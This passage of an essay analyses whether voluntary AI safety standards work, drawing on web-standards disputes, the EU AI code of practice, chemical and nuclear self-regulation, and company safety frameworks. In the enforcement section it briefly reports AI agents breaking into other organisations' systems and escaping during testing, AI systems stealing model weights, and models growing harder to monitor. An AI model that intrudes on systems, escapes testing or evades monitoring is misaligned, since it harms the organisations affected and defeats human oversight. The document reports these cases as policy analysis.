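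The theory is also more reassuring about ordinary technology than about safety. In the model, a body that is too lenient fails to persuade users, which limits how lenient a body an owner can choose. The earlier version of the paper even finds that partial regulation would make things worse when a standard is attractive. But the people a safety standard protects are often not users, so they cannot reject an AI model certified by a lenient body.

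### How one departure can lead to others

As an invented example, suppose four AI developers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. Following a safety standard costs each of them 5. Each developer that follows it gains 0.1 for every percentage point of the market that the standard covers, perhaps because wide coverage makes customers trust the industry's products. A developer that stays out earns 6.

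| Who follows the standard | Market covered | Each follower nets | Each outsider earns | Each outsider earns after a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100% | 5 | – | – |
| All but the 40% firm | 60% | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| The 20% and 10% firms | 30% | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| The 10% firm alone | 10% | −4 | 6 | 4 |
| The 40% firm alone | 40% | −1 | 6 | 4 |

When all four firms follow the standard, each gains 10, pays 5 and nets 5. The largest firm can earn 6 by leaving, so it leaves. Coverage drops to 60%, and the firm with a 30% share nets only 1. It leaves too, and the two smallest firms then lose money by following the standard. Any of the four could have left first, since each would earn 6 by leaving instead of 5 by staying, but the largest firm's departure does the most damage to those who remain.

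Now suppose outsiders face a penalty of 2, such as a fine or a lost government contract. If every firm follows the standard, leaving would cut a firm's earnings from 5 to 4, so everyone stays. But the same penalty would not get the standard started. If no other firm follows it, even the largest firm would earn −1 by adopting it first, compared with 4 if it waits. The penalty would have to exceed 7 before the largest firm would start alone.

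Full membership is also fragile. With a penalty of 2, followers need at least 90% coverage to do as well as outsiders, so the standard can just survive without the 10% firm. If the 20% firm refuses to join for reasons of its own, such as a dislike of regulators, the others net 3 and would do better to leave. The penalty would have to be at least 5 to keep the other three after the largest had left.

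One solution is for each firm to agree to join only if the others do. The firms would then be choosing between 5 and 4, and none would have to join first. Governments used a version of this in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It took effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them.

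Several assumptions produce these results, and some are doubtful:

- An outsider earns 6 whatever the others do. This is the assumption that makes leaving attractive at every stage. It also means that the four firms earn more with no standard (6 each) than with a full one (5 each), so they would have no commercial reason to create it. The case for the standard would rest on harm to the public, which the numbers leave out. If a lack of any standard cut everyone's earnings to 3, for instance because accidents frightened customers away, the firms would want a standard but would still be tempted to let others follow it.
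- Customers do not punish outsiders. Suppose instead that an outsider loses 0.03 for every percentage point that the others cover, because buyers start asking for a certificate. The largest firm would then earn 4.2 by leaving, less than the 5 it gets by staying, and the full standard would hold without any law.
- A follower's gain depends on how much of the market the others cover. If it came from somewhere else, such as a regulator that trusts companies with good procedures, one firm's departure would not hurt the rest.
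- Following the standard costs a small firm as much as a large one, and firms decide one at a time.

This problem does not arise with mobile phone standards because a phone maker that ignored 3GPP's specifications would earn almost nothing. Three disputes over web standards are more instructive because in each, some companies could carry on without the standards body.

### Browser makers leave the W3C

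HTML is the language of web pages. By 2004 the W3C had stopped extending it and was developing a stricter replacement, XHTML 2. Authors would have had to rewrite existing pages to use it. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, the browser makers Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML in ways that would keep old pages working. Most participants in a straw poll were opposed.

Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer had roughly nine-tenths of users, did not join. But the three companies made browsers, so they could implement whatever they wrote. The W3C could publish XHTML 2 but could not make any browser support it.

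The W3C gradually gave way. In 2006 its director, Tim Berners-Lee, admitted that the attempt to move the whole web to the stricter language had not worked. A new W3C group adopted WHATWG's text as its starting point in 2007, and in 2009 the W3C decided to end work on XHTML 2. The two organisations then disagreed about how to publish HTML. The W3C wanted fixed, numbered editions, whereas WHATWG preferred a "living standard" that its editors could change at any time. For several years HTML had two official versions that differed slightly.

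The W3C and WHATWG settled their dispute in May 2019. WHATWG's text became the single version of HTML, and the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own. The W3C can still contribute and endorse snapshots of the text. Anyone can propose a change to the standard, but final authority over it moved from the W3C, which has hundreds of members, to WHATWG's steering group, which consists of the browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

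Leaving probably improved the standard in this case. Old pages kept working, and HTML gained features such as built-in video. Zuckerberg and Huang could reasonably cite it as evidence that a standards body can be wrong and that companies need to be able to leave. However, the browser makers needed to write a replacement because a page has to work in every browser, whereas an AI developer that left a safety standard would not need to write another.

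### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users ask websites not to follow their activity from site to site. When a user turned it on, the browser added the signal "DNT: 1" to each request. The website or advertising company that received the signal decided whether to respect it.

The Do Not Track browser setting had strong support at first. The US Federal Trade Commission backed the idea in 2010, the main browsers added the setting, and the W3C set up a working group in 2011. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, promised at a White House event that its members would begin to honour a browser signal by the end of the year.

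The participants could not agree on what the signal meant. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most data about people who sent it. Many advertisers were willing to stop showing targeted advertisements but wanted to keep collecting data for other purposes. Then Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default did not express a user's choice, and in October 2012 the Alliance said its members did not have to honour a signal sent by default. The Alliance left the working group in 2013.

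The W3C eventually had a detailed specification for Do Not Track, but few companies acted on the signal. The W3C closed the working group in January 2019. Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser the same year, partly because websites could use the signal to help recognise visitors. Mark Nottingham, an engineer with long experience of internet standards, writes that the effort failed because the participants never agreed on what the term meant and because adoption was voluntary (Nottingham (2024), in *Are Internet Standards Competitive or Collaborative?*).

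Do Not Track resembles an AI safety standard more closely than HTML does. It protected the public, but an advertising company that honoured it would have lost income to rivals that did not, and a website that ignored the signal still worked. Browser makers had good reason to join because sending the signal required little of them, but their support could not make up for the absence of the companies that had to change their behaviour.

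Global Privacy Control, a later browser setting similar to Do Not Track, did better once it had legal force. California requires many businesses to treat it as a request not to sell the user's personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring such requests. Companies now take a legal risk if they ignore the signal, which they never did with Do Not Track, but one settlement does not show how many comply.

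### Encrypted Media Extensions

Companies can also decide the outcome by acting before the standards body does. Encrypted Media Extensions is an interface that lets a web page play copy-protected video through separate decryption software in the browser. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed it to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2012. By the time the W3C approved it in 2017, all the main browsers had supported it for about two years.

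Mozilla had opposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) but added it to Firefox in 2015, because it feared that people would switch to another browser if Firefox could not play films from services such as Netflix.

US law can make it illegal to break copy protection, even to look for security flaws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed that the W3C approve EME only if its members promised not to use this law against legitimate security researchers. The members did not agree on such a promise, and in July 2017 Berners-Lee decided to approve EME without it. He argued that if the W3C rejected EME, the companies would continue the work elsewhere, with less attention to users' privacy and security.

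The EFF became the first member to appeal. In the vote that followed, 108 members supported approval, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard in September, and the EFF resigned the same day. Nottingham writes that many people are still bitter about how the dispute ended.

The EFF found it hard to bargain over EME because everyone knew the browser makers could leave the W3C, though they never had to. Withholding approval would not have removed EME from any browser. A safety body could face the same difficulty. If SAFA's founders had already settled on a testing method and built it into their release process, an outside member who wanted a stricter one would have little to offer them or threaten them with.

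### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The closest test in AI is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. The AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the code describes one way to meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Developers could comment on drafts and attend workshops with the experts, so a company could help shape the text and then decline to sign it.

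The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Signatories of the third chapter promise to assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents, but they set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

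On 1 August 2025 the European Commission announced 26 signatories to its AI code of practice, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A later list, on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 names and mentions xAI separately. The two totals alone do not show how many companies changed their minds, because a company can withdraw at any time and some new signatures take a while to appear.

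| Developer | Position on the code |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters |
| Mistral AI, Cohere | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused to sign |

Cohere signed, though its chief executive later accused the largest American laboratories of forming a cartel. He may object less to a common text written by independent experts than to one written by his competitors. No leading Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, signed.

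Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. In a statement reported by Euronews (Kroet, 2025), Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." He complained that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went well beyond the Act. The first complaint seems odd, because legal certainty is the main thing the Commission offers signatories. But a company might reasonably worry about promising something the law does not require and then having to prove that it kept the promise.

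Other developers signed despite having doubts. Google warned that parts of the EU's approach could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder (2025). xAI praised the part of the code that promotes safety but described the copyright provisions as "clearly over-reach". The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

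Because companies could sign chapters separately, xAI accepted the safety measures but not the rest. If the Commission had required companies to sign every chapter, it might have lost xAI's signature on the chapter that matters most for frontier models. However, this option also lets a company choose the chapters it finds least burdensome.

Less demanding commitments may attract more signatures, but codes are hard to compare. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, by the end of July 2026. That code is relevant to many more companies, so the larger number of signatories does not prove that it demands less.

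### What non-signatories still have to do

Meta did not sign the code, but it still has to meet the same legal duties as Google or OpenAI and show by "other adequate means" that it has done so. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a non-signatory must report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act. One way to do this is a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the code.

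The code can influence a company that never signed it. Suppose the code calls for outside experts to test a model and Meta uses only its own staff. Meta could argue that its internal tests are just as good, but it would then be measuring itself against a code it had rejected. xAI is in a similar position on transparency and copyright.

Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. In the four-developer example, the extra scrutiny would count as a penalty for staying out, although nobody has published an estimate of its size.

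Signing brings some influence too. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently, and the Commission will give them any changes to consider. Nottingham observes that latecomers at internet standards bodies struggle to change a text because the others see them as opposing an established consensus. Meta could face the same problem if it signed later.

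Releasing a model openly would not free Meta from these duties. The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its documentation rules, but not those with systemic risk. In September 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model at the time, and had not decided whether to publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Meta's refusal did not set off a collapse like the one in the example. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all remained on the Commission's list, probably because a signatory's main benefit comes from the regulator rather than from how much of the market the code covers. Anthropic gets the same simpler way of showing compliance whether or not Meta signs. The law also limits what a company can save by staying out, since Meta is still legally required to do the risk assessment. Meta's case does not show that a purely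 voluntary body such as SAFA could lose a company of that size as easily.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

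*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI prepared by describing how its safety, security and transparency practices matched the code. A company's own account of its practices is useful mainly as something officials can check.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach had been very cooperative until then. The requests suggested that the office now expected companies either to have signed the code or to have met its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

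Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevented people, or an AI system, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and can be fined for ignoring that one too.

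Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some developers of the most advanced models received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission, so it is unclear whether Meta has in practice faced more questions than the signatories.

Signing has not kept OpenAI or Anthropic from scrutiny. Both received requests for information after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to a Euronews report (summarised in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*). They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. In November the Commission asked both for more, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies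 had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

These cases may also test the limits of the law, because the agents escaped during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Signatories to the code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right, signatories may have promised more than the law requires, which was Kaplan's complaint, and the Commission might struggle to punish them for breaking that part of the promise.

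The Commission also has few people to enforce the Act. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By early October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). But draft rules would give it five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

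In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce both the Act and the code in full. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Martino Lena adds that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these decisions so that the AI Office can compare them across companies, including those that have not signed the code.

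## Whether voluntary safety standards change what companies do

Even if every leading developer joined SAFA, each might behave exactly as it would have if it hadn't joined. It is hard to tell whether a standard changes what companies do, because they choose whether to join. If members are safer than non-members, the standard may have improved them, or careful companies may have been more willing to join. In other cases, companies with poor records can be the more willing ones, because they want to improve their image.

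Comparing the accident rates of a safety scheme's members and non-members can mislead, because the two groups may have differed before anyone joined. In a hypothetical industry, five careful companies have two accidents a year each and five careless ones have six. If the careful five join a scheme that achieves nothing, members will have a third as many accidents as non-members. If the careless five instead join a scheme that cuts their accidents from six to four each, members will still have twice as many as non-members. A simple comparison would therefore favour the useless scheme. To avoid this mistake, researchers look at how companies behaved before they joined, or at companies that joined for reasons unconnected with their safety record.

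The best evidence comes from the American chemical industry. Since 1987 the law has required chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary scheme.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Every member had to adopt it. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public and government distrust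 or consider unsafe.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed an annual report on the company's progress, which nobody outside the company had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

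King and Lenox asked whether informal pressure was enough to change what companies did. Executives met often, so leading companies could embarrass the laggards, and engineers could learn from one another. But a company could also join to improve its reputation without changing anything it did.

They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated each plant's relative emissions:

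relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

The expected figure was what a plant of that size, in the same branch of the industry and the same year, would normally emit. A positive result therefore meant that a plant emitted more than was normal for its type.

The companies that joined in 1990 tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They were also dirtier than others in their branch of the industry. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on little data, because few companies joined or left after 1990. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care reduced pollution and only weak evidence that it did harm.

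The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report a large improvement. But non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, but also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

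Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly by using the fact that a company decides whether to join, but each of its plants has its own emissions. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana then enters the scheme for a reason unrelated to its own pollution, so researchers can compare it with a similar plant whose owner did not join.

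The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of reductions.

The method assumes that what Dow learns at its New Jersey plants does not help it at its Louisiana plants. If it did help, the method would count some of the resulting clean-up as an effect of Responsible Care, making the scheme look better than it was. Every version of the paper found that membership did not reduce pollution on average, but the size of the increase is less certain. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found an increase of 7–9%, and only in some of its models.

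Members might pollute more because joining protects them from criticism. King and Lenox compare the scheme to insurance, because after a spill a company can argue that it was following accepted practice. That protection gives the company less reason to spend money on preventing spills.

### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists found a large benefit when they looked at accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

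A second method, which matched member plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching can miss differences that the data do not record. But the larger estimate depends on the assumption that pressure over pollution affects accidents only by making companies join. A company under such pressure might also replace old pipes and valves, which would prevent accidents even if it never joined. The true effect is uncertain, though even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

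One possible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies therefore had good reason to use what they learned from one another about preventing explosions. If this explanation is right, a voluntary AI standard should do more to stop the theft of a developer's models than to stop customers from using them to hurt others.

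### Expulsion and outside certification

Responsible Care's weak results might have come from its lack of penalties. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade association schemes, which used more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Schemes that had expelled members for breaking the rules avoided attracting the worst polluters, while less successful schemes had no history of expulsion. Lenox and Nash only speculate that expulsion was the reason, since four schemes can differ in many other ways. Their comparison is also about which companies joined, so it doesn't show whether the schemes made them cleaner.

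The chemical association did tighten its rules. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association responded to Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed certification from an independent auditor. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King believes his research with Lenox helped improve the scheme.

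The new requirement allowed a better test, because researchers could compare the change at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same period. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

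These results do not rule out a small improvement, especially for accidents, which are rare. But they give reason to doubt that an outside auditor will make a weak standard effective. An auditor who certifies a management system checks that the company has procedures and follows them. If the procedures contain no demanding target, a company can pass the audit and pollute as before. The White House accord also relies on external auditors but sets no level of risk for them to enforce.

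The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. It gives no figures for non-members, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

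Nuclear power is a better example for supporters of self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote a history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the executives' fear that another serious accident at any company's plant could finish the whole industry.

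INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities and spends about two weeks on site, watching operators work, examining maintenance and interviewing staff. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers, who must answer with a plan to fix any problems. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

The grades have their greatest effect at a private annual meeting of chief executives. INPO shows them how the plants compare, so an executive whose plant did badly has to face colleagues who know that the plant's failings endanger their own companies. Most of these executives had spent their careers in the same industry and cared about one another's opinions. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages staff to be frank with inspectors but prevents the public from judging the plants for itself.

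The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant by 2000, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

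Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much peer pressure depends on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

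American reactors became more reliable. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit. However, the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a financial reason to keep their reactors running. Because every operator joined INPO at about the same time, there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this makes such schemes difficult to evaluate. The case for INPO therefore depends on Rees's detailed history, without a statistical test like the one Responsible Care failed.

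### Whether AI developers share the nuclear industry's advantages

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. Their leaders know one another and could meet in one room, as the White House lunch showed. Staff also move between the companies and bring ideas about good practice with them.

The greatest difference between the utilities and AI developers is competition. In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies, and state regulators let them recover approved costs from their customers. A manager in Georgia could teach a plant in Illinois how to avoid a fault without losing business to it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers. A Google engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model could learn methods worth a lot of money. Independent evaluators can reduce this problem, but they cannot shame a chief executive the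 way another chief executive can.

AI developers also depend less on one another's safety than nuclear companies did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Google could keep selling its models. A much worse accident might change that, but the companies' leaders disagree about how likely one is. Nuclear executives already agreed that a serious accident could happen, because a reactor had just melted.

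No American agency can halt a frontier AI developer's operations the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can halt a nuclear plant's. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model in Europe, but its enforcement powers are only months old. AI developers also have no shared insurer that raises their premiums after a bad inspection. In the penalties and competition they face, they are closer to the chemical companies of 1990 than to nuclear operators. A standards body that copied only INPO's inspections and private meetings would lack much of what made them work.

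### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies have made two sets of voluntary safety promises to governments. The Biden administration announced the first in July 2023, with eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and report on what the models could do. The White House set no penalties for breaking these promises and created no system for checking whether companies kept them.

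Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched documents each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if these showed that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, then settled the rest with their colleagues. The average company scored 53%.

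| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% |
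| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. But a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it, and the researchers could count only what they could read. The low scores therefore don't necessarily contradict the idea that companies take most care over harms they would suffer themselves. The researchers accept that full disclosure would help thieves, but they think most companies could safely reveal more.

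Other scores overstate what the companies did. Their highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because a company that made neither received full marks automatically. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the promise was too vague to support a stricter test.

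The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with about 41% for the other companies. The Forum's published guidance may have helped its members, but they are also mostly large companies with the staff to do safety work and write about it. Similarly, the first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The two groups had almost the same time to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments when it signed.

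In the chemical industry, dirtier companies were more likely to join the voluntary program. The reverse was probably true in AI, because the White House began with companies that already had safety teams and wanted to be seen as responsible. Nobody scored these companies on the same questions before July 2023 or compared them with similar developers that never signed. The results therefore show which signatories could document keeping their promises, but not whether the promises changed what any of them did.

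### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, went further. Twenty companies signed the commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

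The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Late that year, eight of the 20 companies had still not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

The timing of the other 12 is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they would probably have had them anyway. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and xAI released a draft that month. It is unlikely that so many companies chose the same few weeks by chance. The Seoul promise seems to have made several leading developers write down a policy, or at least write it sooner.

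A written policy may still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds risks, judges how serious they are, reduces them and decides who is responsible. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

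These scores are much lower than the White House ones because Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments precise enough to hold a company to, whereas Wang and colleagues asked only whether a company had done something. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss stopping development. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most also scored close to zero for looking for dangers not yet identified.

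Because a new industry was likely to do badly on such a test, Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that the science is not the only obstacle. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices together would earn 75%, even though steps such as appointing a risk officer or giving auditors a role don't require a scientific breakthrough.

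The researchers worked at SaferAI, which promotes stricter risk management, and based the test on a framework that some of them had helped to write. They also scored policy documents without inspecting the companies, so a score could understate or overstate how careful a developer is in practice.

### How Anthropic rewrote its own standard

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, scored highest partly because it was unusually definite. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards that the policy required. The policy had set out in advance what to do when tests were inconclusive,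 though a cautious company might have done the same without a written rule.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause unilaterally from its safety policy. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safety work.

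Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped while less careful rivals carried on, those rivals would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to study the most advanced models. It had hoped its thresholds would lead to common rules, but governments had not followed. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The strongest security measures, meant to keep out the spy agencies of powerful states, might be beyond any single company.

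The first reason, the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, is serious because a pause by one developer might reduce the total risk very little. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult. Outsiders who had relied on the promise learned that the company could withdraw it before it was tested.

Chris Painter of METR, who read a draft, welcomed the plans for more public reporting but worried that without firm thresholds danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A condition that depends on being in the lead is also weak when three developers are nearly level, because each can conclude that it isn't clearly ahead and need not wait. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies that judge their own risks against their competitors' could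 lower their standards together.

They had also complained that companies sometimes weakened their frameworks without explaining why. Anthropic did explain why it weakened its own, and because its rules had been specific, anyone could see what it had given up.

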